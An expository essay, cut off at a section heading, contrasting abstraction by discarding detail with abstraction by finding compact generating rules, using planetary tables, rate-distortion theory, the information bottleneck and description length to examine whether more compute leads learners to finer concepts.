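# Two Senses of Abstraction: Discarding Detail and Finding Compact Structure

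## Two meanings of abstraction and one claim about compute

Abstraction means replacing a detailed description of something with a simpler one that still serves a purpose. Psychologists, philosophers, physicists and computer scientists use the word for two quite different operations. One groups different cases by dropping the details that distinguish them, as the word "chair" does for objects of every size, colour and material. The other finds a short rule that generates many cases, as Newton's law of gravitation generates the paths of the planets. The difference matters for a claim about artificial intelligence, that learners with more computing power, or "compute", will form finer concepts.

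### One table, treated in two ways

A table that gives the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun, once a day for 250 years, to the nearest arcsecond (a 3,600th of a degree), has about 91,000 entries. The size of such a table is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits can tell four possibilities apart, three bits can tell eight apart, and in general *N* possibilities take log₂ *N* bits, rounded up. A full circle has 1,296,000 arcseconds, so each entry takes 21 bits and the whole table takes about 1.9 million.

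Rounding is the obvious way to shrink the table. To the nearest degree, each entry has 360 possible values and takes 9 bits, which reduces the table to about 820,000 bits. Recording only which of the twelve zodiac signs Mars is in takes 4 bits a day, or about 365,000 bits in all. This is coarse-graining, a form of abstraction that treats different cases as the same and discards the differences between them. Two days on which Mars's positions differed by a third of a degree may now have identical entries, and someone with only the rounded table can't tell those positions apart. Often the lost precision isn't needed. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Topocentric Configuration of Major Solar System Bodies* gives deliberately low-precision positions for tasks like planning an observing session or pointing a telescope.

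The other way to shrink the table is structural compression, which is abstraction by finding a short rule that generates the entries. Mars's orbit is very close to an ellipse. NASA JPL's *Planetary Orbital Elements*, a reference table, describes each planet's orbit with six numbers: the size of the ellipse, how elongated it is, three angles that fix how it sits in space, and the planet's place along it. Six more numbers give the rate at which each of these changes per century. With those twelve numbers and a formula, anyone can compute Mars's position on any day in a 250-year span to within about 25 arcseconds. At 64 bits each, the numbers take 768 bits, and a program to turn them into positions might take a few thousand more.

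| What one keeps for Mars | Approximate size | What one gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry, to the arcsecond | 1.9 million bits | The original table |
| Every entry, to the degree | 820,000 bits | Each position to within half a degree |
| The zodiac sign for each day | 365,000 bits | The right twelfth of the circle |
| Twelve numbers and a program | A few thousand bits | Each position to within about 25 arcseconds |
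| The same, plus a daily correction | 550,000 bits | The original table |

The same recipe is less accurate for Saturn, where NASA JPL puts the error at about 600 arcseconds. Much of that error comes from Jupiter's pull on Saturn, which a slowly drifting ellipse captures badly. Newton's law accounts for the pull without any additions, because it applies to every pair of bodies. Given the mass, starting position and starting velocity of the Sun and each planet, it generates all the orbits together, and relativity adds only small corrections. Replacing several separate rules with one in this way is called unification.

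The law is shorter than the printed table but takes more computation to use, because each position has to be calculated instead of looked up. In 1977 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the law to compute planetary positions from 1411 BC to AD 3001, which took six million steps and nine days on a mainframe.

### Models and lossy compression

Here, a model is anything that a person or machine can use in place of the data to answer questions about it. The table rounded to degrees and the twelve numbers with their formula are both models of Mars's motion. A trained neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers set by training, is also a model.

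Lossless compression removes only redundancy, so unpacking a zip file restores the original exactly. Lossy compression permanently discards some information. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photograph that would take about 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes about 3 as a JPEG. JPEG saves space by discarding fine variations of colour that human eyes barely register. The details a lossy method should discard therefore depend on who will use the result and for what.

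Conklin describes large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, in the same terms. They are trained on tens of terabytes of text, but a finished model takes up only gigabytes, so it cannot store all the text verbatim. It retains whatever helps to predict the next piece of text.

Coarse-graining is always lossy, but structural compression can be lossy or lossless. The twelve numbers for Mars are lossy because they miss by up to 25 arcseconds. Adding a list of daily corrections at 6 bits each reproduces the original table exactly, and the numbers and corrections together take up less than a third of its size. Conklin compares lossless formats to a lookup table that stores every quirk. That comparison fits a stored recording, but not a table that somebody can regenerate from a law and a list of corrections.

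Researchers use the terms inconsistently. According to *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), a review of ways to simplify models of cause and effect, "coarsening" is often a generic synonym for abstraction. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) starts from the physicist's example of a mass rolling along a frictionless plane. It treats abstraction as compression whose quality depends on the questions one wants to answer, and says that an abstraction need not be a coarse-graining.

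In psychology, *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction* separates three senses of the word. Something abstract may have no material referent, keep only some attributes of what it describes, or apply to many instances of a category. The third sense still covers different kinds of representation, because the taxonomy counts both rules and prototypes (typical examples) as abstract.

Both operations can appear in a single work. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Most of the mathematics concerns grouping, in which a function maps each state of the world to an abstract state that several states may share. In the conclusion, Abel instead suggests that if the worlds that matter follow simple underlying laws, abstraction may be "the process of recovering this simplicity" from an agent's own experience. Abel also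 concedes that grouping states is limited because it cannot express the objects and relations that ordinary language describes.

### What "capacity" covers

Arguments about abstraction usually rely on a learner's limits, described with words like "capacity", "resources" or "compute". These words can refer to at least six different resources.

- Memory is how much a learner can store. It decides whether the full Mars table fits.
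- Information rate is how many bits of each observation get through to the learner's decision. A navigator who has one second to glance at an instrument works at a low rate, however good the instrument.
- Model size is the room available for the model itself, which for a neural network means the number of adjustable numbers.
- Context length is how much material a language model can take in at once when it produces an answer.
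- Running time is the number of steps between a question and its answer. The nine-day calculation was expensive in this resource and cheap in stored numbers.
- Search and training compute is the work that goes into finding the model in the first place. Kepler spent years of hand calculation before settling on an ellipse for Mars, and anyone who uses the ellipse today skips that work.

These limits can trade off against one another. Replacing the Mars table with a law saves memory but takes more running time. A bigger computer also doesn't have to relax all six limits at once. A firm may use ten times as much compute to train a network of the same size, or give a finished network more time to answer.

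The amount and quality of data limit an agent separately from computing power. No computer can extract information from ten blurry sightings of Mars that the sightings do not contain. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, list lack of computing power, time and memory among the causes of limited information processing. They treat small samples and noisy signals separately, which impose a limit however much computing power is available. Abel likewise names data, computational resources and "perceptual bandwidth" as separate limits on an agent.

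Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the simplified models of early computer science to scarce computational resources. Under that heading the paper includes small memories and slow processors, but also poor sensors and the difficulty of collecting large datasets, which are limits on data rather than compute.

### The claim that more compute means finer concepts

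Set out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. Learners form abstractions because they lack the capacity to work with the world in full detail.
2. More compute gives a learner more capacity.
3. So a learner with more compute needs fewer abstractions, and those it keeps draw finer distinctions.

The first premise has serious support. Researchers had tended to see abstraction as extra work, the costly business of sorting things into groups. Genewein and Braun turn this round and argue that groups appear when a decision-maker is unable to tell things apart. In their mathematical model, a decision-maker with no capacity responds to every observation in the same way. One with unlimited capacity behaves in a way that is "very observation-specific". (The model belongs to a branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression.)

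*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) makes an even stronger claim: the amount of computation an agent can perform, measured physically by the heat it can shed, strictly determines the resolution at which it perceives the world. Abstract states require little computation and are available to any agent, while specific states require a lot.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), considers the extreme case of a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. Such a model doesn't need the concept "tree", because it always passes along all the low-level information. Wentworth expects real systems to keep using abstractions, because they won't have anything like that capacity any time soon.

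Sun applies the argument to today's AI with the example of a road junction. A human driver cannot track the speed and likely path of every car and pedestrian, so a traffic light reduces the scene to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that exchange data and predict one another's movements could skip the light and determine directly whether it is safe to go. Sun generalises that as computing resources grow, machines can build richer models of the world and need less explicit reasoning with symbols to make up for what the models leave out. But Sun adds that every model still omits something, and that even rich models need inference and planning.

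A traffic light is a clear example of coarse-graining, since thousands of different scenes share one colour. But Sun also lists other abstractions that follow "the same computational strategy", including scientific theories, which replace complicated phenomena with compact mathematical descriptions. This extends the argument from traffic lights to theories such as Newton's law.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* similarly combines the two senses in its definition of abstraction. A state is abstract if its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down, is small, and irreversible coarse-graining produces such states. The zodiac sign of Mars and the twelve numbers for its orbit both have short descriptions, but a reader can recover the daily positions only from the numbers.

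The claim therefore has two readings. On the resolution reading, it concerns how finely a learner divides cases. As its capacity grows, a learner that could once distinguish only zodiac signs can distinguish degrees, and then arcseconds. One would test this by counting the categories that weaker and stronger learners use, or by measuring how many bits of information distinguishing the cases their internal states retain.

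On the rule reading, the claim is about how compact and general a learner's rules are. If compact laws are a workaround for limited resources, a learner with ample resources should need them less and rely more on longer models that treat more cases individually. The relevant measures are the length of the learner's rules and the range of cases each rule covers.

A person could accept the claim on one reading and reject it on the other, because the two quantities can diverge. For Mars, the twelve numbers and their program give the planet's position about seventy times more accurately than the table rounded to degrees, and they take up less than a hundredth of the space.

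### Why it matters for understanding AI systems

Researchers who study what a neural network has learned look for parts of it that match human concepts, and they sometimes find them. *Alignment By Default* points to networks in which "tree" corresponds to a single unit, or to one direction in the activity of a few units. Wentworth hopes that even something as complicated as human values might have a similarly simple location, which people could then find and use. He puts the chance at around 70% for a broad class of systems trained to predict. The molecule-by-molecule simulation would have no such location for "tree", though it would contain all the information about the trees.

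So it matters in practice whether more compute leads to finer categories or to more general rules. If it mainly splits categories, it might replace "tree" with hundreds of narrower concepts that have no names, and the people inspecting the network would need some way to group them again. Fewer and more general rules would leave less to read, but each rule might rest on ideas that no human science has yet used. Human memory and attention, which limit what those people can follow, have changed little while computers have grown, as Sun observes. For the same reason, a pedestrian at a junction full of self-driving cars would still want a traffic light.

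## Abstraction by discarding detail under a capacity limit

A traffic light with three colours can give a driver at most 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3) about the junction ahead. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as part of information theory, describes how best to use such a limited capacity. It gives the smallest number of bits that can describe something to within a chosen error. Genewein and Braun's model of abstraction applies the theory to decisions, with the learner's information rate as the capacity.

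### Rate and distortion

The textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) starts with a source, which is anything that produces data at random with known probabilities, such as a thermometer that gives one reading an hour. In a code for these readings, an encoder replaces a run of readings with a label from a fixed list, and a decoder turns the label back into estimated readings. The decoder gives the same estimates for all runs that share a label, so a code with fewer labels than possible runs is a coarse-graining. The rate is the number of bits in a label divided by the number of readings it covers.

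The distortion is the penalty for an estimate that differs from the truth, often the square of the difference. A badly chosen penalty preserves the wrong details. Cover and Thomas mention a speech recording shifted slightly in time, which sounds the same to a listener but has a large squared error.

The lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below a level *D* depends on mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A report of whether a fair die landed high (4 to 6) or low (1 to 3) carries one bit about the roll. If the report is wrong a tenth of the time, it carries only 0.53 bits. Writing *X* for the reading and *X̂* for the estimate, Cover and Thomas prove that the lowest achievable rate is

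R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂),

where the minimum runs over every way of assigning estimates to readings, including random ways, that keeps the average distortion within *D*.

For readings that follow a bell curve, with squared error as the penalty, the formula becomes

R(D) = ½ log₂(variance / D).

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is also the distortion when someone has no information and always guesses the mean. Each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error. If temperatures typically differ from the mean by 8 degrees, one bit per reading reduces the typical error to 4 degrees, two bits to 2 degrees and three bits to 1 degree. Reaching these figures requires coding long runs of readings together. Coding each reading separately, with one bit to record whether it is above or below the mean, leaves a squared error of 36%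 of the variance instead of 25%.

Real observations usually have many parts, which must share a limited number of bits. Suppose three independent, normally distributed quantities have variances of 16, 4 and 1. With one bit per observation, the best code uses all of it on the first quantity. With three bits, it uses two on the first and one on the second. It uses none on the third until the limit exceeds three bits. Under a tight limit, the best code therefore discards the least variable quantities altogether.

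### Putting a price on information

Genewein and Braun replace the reading with an observation *o*, the estimate with an action *a*, and the penalty with a utility U(a, o), the value of the action in that situation. Before observing anything, their decision-maker takes each action with a habitual probability p₀(a). After an observation, it switches to new probabilities p(a|o). The model penalizes this switch by the average of ln[p(a|o) / p₀(a)] over the actions it then takes. This penalty is zero if the observation doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as they move away from habit.

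The best response maximises the expected utility minus 1/β times the cost. The number 1/β is the price of information in units of utility, so a large β means cheap information. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the net score. This requires U(a, o) − (1/β) ln[p(a|o) / p₀(a)] to have the same value for every action in use. Solving for the response gives

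p(a|o) = p₀(a) e^(βU(a,o)) / Z(o),

where Z(o), the sum of p₀(a) e^(βU(a,o)) over all actions, makes the probabilities add up to one. The response is the habit, reweighted towards actions that pay well in the situation at hand.

The habit itself is also open to choice. Averaged over all observations, the cost is lowest when the habit equals the decision-maker's own average behaviour:

p(a) = Σₒ p(o) p(a|o).

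With that habit in place of p₀, the average cost is exactly the mutual information between observations and actions. The whole problem is then to maximise

expected utility − (1/β) × I(O; A),

which is the rate-distortion problem with utility in place of distortion. (Natural logarithms measure information in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.)

The response and habit equations depend on each other. A computer can solve them together by guessing a habit, calculating the responses, averaging them into a new habit and repeating until nothing changes. Situations form a group when the decision-maker responds to all of them with the same probabilities, though nothing in the set-up requires it to form groups.

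### Two tasks and a compromise

Genewein and Braun's simplest example has two equally likely tasks, and the decision-maker always observes which one it faces. An action is a pair of numbers. The reward is the first number in the first task and the distance between the two numbers in the second.

| Action | Earns in task 1 | Earns in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
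| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A decision-maker that uses its observation can earn 1 every time by choosing the specialist action for the task. One that ignores the observation does best by choosing the compromise, (0.7, 0), which earns 0.7.

The price at which it should switch follows from the response equation. Every action in use has a net score of (1/β) ln Z(o), so the best habit is the one that makes the average of ln Z(o) largest. If the habit is always to compromise, Z is e^(0.7β) in both tasks. If the habit is an even split between the specialist actions, one of them earns 1 and the other 0 whichever task comes up, so Z is ½(e^β + 1) in both. A mixture of the two habits gives a value in between and can't beat the better one. The compromise therefore wins until

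½(e^β + 1) > e^(0.7β).

At β = 1 the left side is 1.86 and the right side is 2.01, so the compromise is better. At β = 3 they are 10.5 and 8.2, so specialising is better. The two sides are equal at β ≈ 1.8, or 1/β ≈ 0.55, which is where Genewein and Braun found an abrupt transition in the simulation. They also saw three actions become equally likely there, which makes sense because every mixture of the two habits does equally well at the exact crossing point.

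Just past the crossing, the decision-maker picks the right specialist action about 86% of the time. Its expected utility jumps from 0.7 to 0.86 and its information rate from zero to 0.41 bits, as one category becomes two with no intermediate stage. A decision-maker with a fixed limit of 0.2 bits instead of a penalty per bit would do best to compromise about half the time and specialise the rest, for an average utility of about 0.78. Weissman, Celentano and colleagues call this kind of mixing time-sharing in their lecture notes, *Lossy Compression & Rate Distortion Theory* (2015).

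As the penalty on information falls further, the rate rises towards one bit and the utility towards 1. The rate never exceeds one bit, because one bit is enough to tell two equally likely tasks apart.

### Where refinement stops

In the two-task example the categories end up as fine as the observations. In Genewein and Braun's next experiment they do not. An action is now a pattern of black and white cells on a three-by-three grid, and there are three tasks:

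- The first pays one unit per black cell, but only if at least one row and one column are entirely white. The most a pattern can earn is 4.
- The second pays 4 for any pattern with exactly four black cells and nothing for the rest.
- The third pays one unit per black cell if the number of black cells is even, so the best patterns have eight.

When information use is heavily penalized (β = 0.1), the decision-maker uses the same four-cell patterns for all three tasks, though they yield only half the maximum reward on the third. At β = 10, it uses eight-cell patterns for the third task. If the tasks are equally likely, the split occurs at β = ¼ ln 2, or about 0.17, by the same kind of calculation as before.

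The first two tasks remain merged even at β = 10. Of the 126 patterns with four black cells, nine also leave a row and a column white, and these nine are optimal for both tasks. Using any of the other 117 for the second task would require more information without improving performance, so the decision-maker gives them a probability of zero, and would do so at any higher β. Its behaviour never uses more than 0.92 bits, while telling all three tasks apart would take 1.58 bits.

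More capacity therefore refines categories only as far as the finer distinctions help with the task. An astrologer who only needs to know which zodiac sign Mars is in gains nothing from a table that gives its position in arcseconds, even if the table is easy to read.

In some tasks, every extra distinction helps. When the quantity being described follows a bell curve and the error is squared, each further bit reduces the error, but by less than the bit before. The first bit removes 75% of the original variance, the second 19% and the third 5%. If each bit carries a fixed penalty, it is best to stop when the next bit would reduce the error by less than the penalty. Cutting the penalty to a quarter justifies exactly one more bit.

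Engineers face a similar case when they replace a continuous system, such as a moving machine, with a finite list of states that software can check. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) uses rate-distortion theory to derive a minimum size for such an abstraction, given how closely its trajectories must follow the real ones on average. Each increase in accuracy can therefore require a finer model.

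### The smallest sufficient summary

The stopping point can be defined without a particular list of tasks. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on a given question. Suppose we want to estimate a coin's bias from 100 tosses. Recording every toss takes 100 bits. Recording only the number of heads takes 7 bits, and that number is a sufficient statistic because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

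*The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (2010), a paper on the firing of nerve cells, calls a summary *T* of data *X* sufficient for predicting *Y* if it carries as much information about *Y* as *X* does, that is, if I(T; Y) = I(X; Y). A sufficient summary is minimal if one can calculate it from every other sufficient summary, so it contains nothing superfluous. The minimal sufficient summary puts two values of *X* in the same category exactly when they imply the same probabilities for *Y*. Any coarser grouping would lose information about *Y*, and any finer one would add distinctions that don't help predict it.

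How useful this is depends on the data. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. Under the definition above, one always exists, but it may merge almost no observations, since two observations rarely imply exactly the same probabilities. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* cites a related theorem from the 1930s, which states that only a class of distributions called the exponential family allows a summary to stay the same size as data grows without losing anything relevant. The coin belongs to that class, but much real data does not.

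The information bottleneck is a method for such cases, where a good short summary has to lose something. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, look for a short code for *X* that keeps as much information as possible about *Y*. Their examples include images of faces, where the relevant information is the name of the person, and speech sounds, where it is the words. The method minimises

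I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

so β now sets how much each relevant bit is worth. The solution has the same form as Genewein and Braun's response equation:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) e^(−β × divergence).

The divergence measures how much predictions about *Y* made from category *t* differ from those made from *x* itself. It replaces a hand-picked penalty, so a researcher only has to choose *Y*. At low β everything falls into one category. As β rises, categories split wherever the split improves the predictions most. Splitting can improve the predictions only up to a limit, because no summary of *X* can contain more information about *Y* than *X* does.

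*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) applies the bottleneck to prediction, compressing the past of a sequence while keeping information about its future. The minimal sufficient statistic then consists of causal states, groups of histories that imply the same probabilities for everything that follows. It proves that the method recovers exactly these states as the penalty on retained information falls towards zero.

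One of their examples is a random string of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 0 the next digit is always 1, and after a 1 it is either digit with equal probability. Five different histories of length three are possible (111, 110, 101, 011 and 010), and recording which one occurred takes 2.25 bits on average. Only the last digit matters for predicting the future, so the method merges the five histories into two states, which take 0.92 bits on average and are as useful for prediction as the full history. The other 59% of the information about the past is useless for prediction, so it isn't worth keeping at any capacity.

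Still and colleagues also study a sequence that leaves less to discard. In it, two random digits precede a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. All eight histories of length three imply different futures, so a perfect predictor must distinguish them all. A model with four states is a third of the size and captures half of the predictive information. How far a learner should refine its categories therefore depends on the structure of the world as well as on the question.

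The argument for stopping at the causal states, rather than making finer distinctions, requires some penalty on each bit of information kept about the past, however small. Still and colleagues show that a finer grouping with the same predictive power scores worse than the causal states by the penalty per bit times the number of extra bits. If the penalty is exactly zero, the two score the same, which gives no reason to prefer either. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* describes the causal states as the result of first maximising the information about the future, then minimising the information about the past. A learner that takes only the first step may keep any number of distinctions that don't improve prediction. So the theory establishes which distinctions are worth keeping, but a learner with spare capacity will drop the others only if something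 in its design or training favours keeping less information.

### How much detail learners keep in experiments

Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, limited how much information could pass through a bottleneck in neural networks that sort images. In one experiment with ten kinds of clothing, the network used several prototypes for some kinds when the limit was loose, including two for handbags. As the researchers tightened the limit, categories merged until T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses all shared one prototype.

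The researchers then gave the networks a new task, sorting the images into tops, shoes and everything else, with one labelled example per group. Accuracy peaked at about 70% for an intermediate level of detail. Coarser categories did worse because they merged images that belonged in different groups, and finer ones did worse because there were too few labels to cover them all. Scarce data therefore also favours coarse categories. With plenty of labels, every network above a certain level of detail did about equally well, as expected if more detail stops helping with the task at some point.

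Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, measures that point for agents that plan in small simulated worlds. The agent begins with a coarse grouping of situations and actions and refines it in stages. Two kinds of error limit its performance, and Rosas proves that

error in estimated value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The number γ, which is below one, sets how much the agent values future rewards. Learning error arises because the agent has not finished solving the simplified problem, while abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. A finer grouping would bring little benefit while the learning error is larger, so the agent refines its grouping only when the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

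Rosas ran the method on three standard test problems and recorded how much detail the agent used when it first played optimally. Rosas compared this with an exact grouping, which merges combinations of situation and action only if they are fully interchangeable for planning.

| Problem | Situation–action pairs | Share kept by exact grouping | Share kept at first optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (find the way to a goal) | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
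| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

The shares are effective numbers calculated from mutual information, because the method can assign a pair partly to one group and partly to another. The agent needs less detail than the exact grouping because exact grouping preserves the value of every option, while an agent only has to know which option is best to play well. Most of the saving came from merging actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places, and from merging locations in Four Rooms.

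In a fourth problem, the agent keeps a ring of computers running by rebooting those that fail. Each added computer doubles the number of possible situations, but the agent needed a smaller fraction of the detail for near-optimal performance as the ring grew. It mostly needed local information, such as whether a failed machine had failed neighbours. All four problems have few enough situations to list in full, so these results show that large reductions in detail are possible, but not how common they are in messier settings.

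*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, on language models. It measures how much information a model's internal states retain about the preceding text and about the text that follows, using published snapshots from throughout the training of the OLMo 2 models. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), both quantities rose at first. The models then gradually shed information about the preceding text and came close to the ideal of keeping only what helped with prediction. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but not the second, and drifted slowly away from this ideal.

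Capacity here means model size, and the larger models discarded detail more efficiently. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that learners discard detail only because they lack room for it. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only three sizes and the measurements capture only stretches of up to about four words or word fragments. Across 47 models from several families, though, those with a higher ratio of useful to retained information also tended to score better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

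Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the categories of more than 40 language models with those of people, using 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments. They grouped the items by how similarly each model represents them. The groups matched human categories such as "bird" and "furniture" far better than chance. But the models captured little of the structure inside a category, such as people's judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a bat. The models' categories were more efficient than the human ones on a score that adds the bits a grouping uses to the spread of items within each group.

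Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance. The comparison itself probably creates part of this gap, because the method that produced the models' groups minimises the same spread that the score penalises. Efficiency in rate-distortion theory also depends on the purpose. People use "bird" for cooking, hunting, stories and conversation, and a grouping that looks inefficient for one of these may be efficient for all of them together.

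### Bits of information and processor steps

Genewein and Braun attribute abstraction to limited computational capacity, but this describes their equations loosely. The equations penalize the number of bits that pass from observation to action, regardless of how many steps it takes to work out the action.

The information cost can stay small while the computation needed to find the best habit grows enormously. Suppose the grid in Genewein and Braun's experiment were ten-by-ten instead of three-by-three. With three tasks to tell apart, the information cost still could not exceed 1.58 bits. But the standard way of solving the equations calculates the utility of every pattern for every task, and the number of patterns would rise from 512 to about 10³⁰. Genewein and Braun acknowledge that their framework leaves out this computation.

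More computing power can raise the information rate if processing was limiting it, as when a robot has too little time to analyse each camera image. If the learner already receives all the information it needs, more computing power may help it find a better action without changing how finely it distinguishes situations.

Genewein and Braun suggest one procedure that would connect bits with computational steps. A decision-maker could draw candidate actions from its habit, rejecting them until it finds a suitable one. A response that departs from habit by *k* bits then takes at least 2^*k* draws on average, so each further bit doubles this minimum, and ten more bits multiply it by about a thousand.

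## Abstraction by finding a short generating rule

A code with a limited rate shortens a description by losing accuracy, but some data can be described more briefly with no loss, because a rule predicts most of what each new measurement would add. Two fields study such rules. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and statisticians use description length to choose between models of their data.

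### A falling ball in 4,260 bits

Suppose a ball drops down an airless 100-metre shaft. During the fall, which lasts about four and a half seconds, an instrument records the ball's height a thousand times, to the nearest tenth of a millimetre. Each reading takes 20 bits, so the full table takes 20,000 bits.

The ball's height after *t* seconds is h₀ + v₀t − ½gt², where h₀ is its starting height, v₀ its starting speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the formula and the instructions for using it take 200 bits and each of the three constants takes 20, the rule takes 260 bits. Instrument noise puts the readings up to 0.8 millimetres above or below the calculated heights. A 4-bit correction, chosen from 16 possibilities, turns each calculated height into the actual reading. The rule and the 1,000 corrections together take 4,260 bits and are enough to recover every reading exactly.

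Keeping only every hundredth reading takes even fewer bits, 200, but discards the other 990 readings. Someone who already knew the formula could work out its constants from the ten that remain, then calculate the missing heights to within a millimetre or so. The exact readings would still be lost, and the 200 bits don't include the formula.

The 260 bits of rule and 4,000 bits of corrections form a two-part code. The first part is a model, and the second is the residual, the detail that the model does not predict. A rule like this shortens the description only if there are enough readings. It takes 260 bits to state and saves 16 bits per reading, so the two-part code is shorter than the plain table once there are at least 17 readings. For ten readings, the table takes 200 bits and the two-part code takes 300.

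### Choosing a model by description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this comparison into a general method. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version: among the hypotheses under consideration, choose the *H* that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data *D* using the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns the data a probability P(D | H), then L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H), so data that is more likely under the hypothesis takes fewer bits to describe. For example, if a correction is equally likely to take any of 16 values, each value has a probability of 1/16 and takes 4 bits to describe.

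For the ball, the sum rules out models that are too simple as well as models that are too complicated.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plain table) | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| A straight line | 240 | 17,000 | 17,240 |
| The formula for free fall | 260 | 4,000 | 4,260 |
| A curve through every point | 20,000 or more | 0 | 20,000 or more |

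The straight line needs one fewer constant but misses the true heights by several metres, so the corrections are large. The last curve is a polynomial, a sum of powers of *t*, with a thousand coefficients. A polynomial of this size can pass through any thousand points, but writing it down takes as much room as the table. It also fits the noise as closely as the fall itself. Grünwald notes that such curves typically predict new data from the same source very badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

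The same sum decides how precisely to state the constants. Writing g with 10 bits instead of 20 could put the calculated height 5 centimetres out by the end of the fall, and the corrections would grow by far more than the ten bits saved. (Kolmogorov's structure function describes this kind of trade-off by recording the best fit available at each model length.)

More data can justify a longer rule. Suppose the shaft contains a trace of air, and a term for its drag adds 50 bits to the rule. With a thousand readings, including the term shortens the total description if it reduces the average correction by more than 0.05 bits. With a hundred thousand readings, a reduction of more than 0.0005 bits per reading is enough. So a learner with more data may end up with a more detailed law, even though it is still looking for the shortest total description.

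The method's weak point is L(H), because the length of a hypothesis depends on the code used to describe it. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis may have a short description under one code and a very long one under another, so a careless choice of code makes the result arbitrary. In practice, a two-part code for a neural network also has to round the parameters to some precision, and the choice of precision affects the trade-off, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains. A prequential code avoids this problem because it doesn't encode the parameters. It encodes each item using predictions from a model fitted to the earlier items, and a receiver can fit the same model after decoding those items.

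### The shortest possible program

Allowing any computer program as a hypothesis leads to Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin defined independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops, however long the program takes to run.

Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third is random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A good code based on that proportion can shorten it to about 7,200 bits, but the exact order of the digits remains unpredictable.

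Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be generated by such a program. A short rule for a long table is therefore strong evidence of a pattern, provided that nobody designed the programming language around that table.

The choice of language matters only up to a constant. A machine for language B can run a program written in language A if the program comes with an interpreter, which is itself a program of fixed length. The shortest descriptions in the two languages therefore satisfy

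|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where *c* does not depend on *x*. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, it hardly affects the comparison for a billion bits of data. But it is almost 400 times as long as the rule for the ball. A language with a built-in command for free fall could reduce that rule to little more than its three constants. With small samples, as Grünwald points out, the preferred hypothesis can depend on arbitrary details of the language.

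No program can calculate K(x) for every string. Suppose one existed that was a million bits long. With a few hundred extra bits, it could go through all strings from shortest to longest and print the first with a complexity above two million. The extended program would be just over a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. Testing every candidate program in order of length also fails, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all.

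The length of any program that prints the data is an upper limit on their complexity. More searching can lower that limit by finding a shorter program, but in general nobody can prove that no shorter one exists. The search therefore has no clear stopping point, unlike coarse-graining for a fixed purpose, which can stop when finer distinctions no longer help.

Practical versions of minimum description length restrict the description language so that the shortest description can be computed. A statistician might allow only polynomials, for instance. According to Grünwald, some regular data will then look irregular. A short program can print the digits of π, but a method limited to low-degree polynomials would find no pattern in them.

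### One rule for fifty bodies

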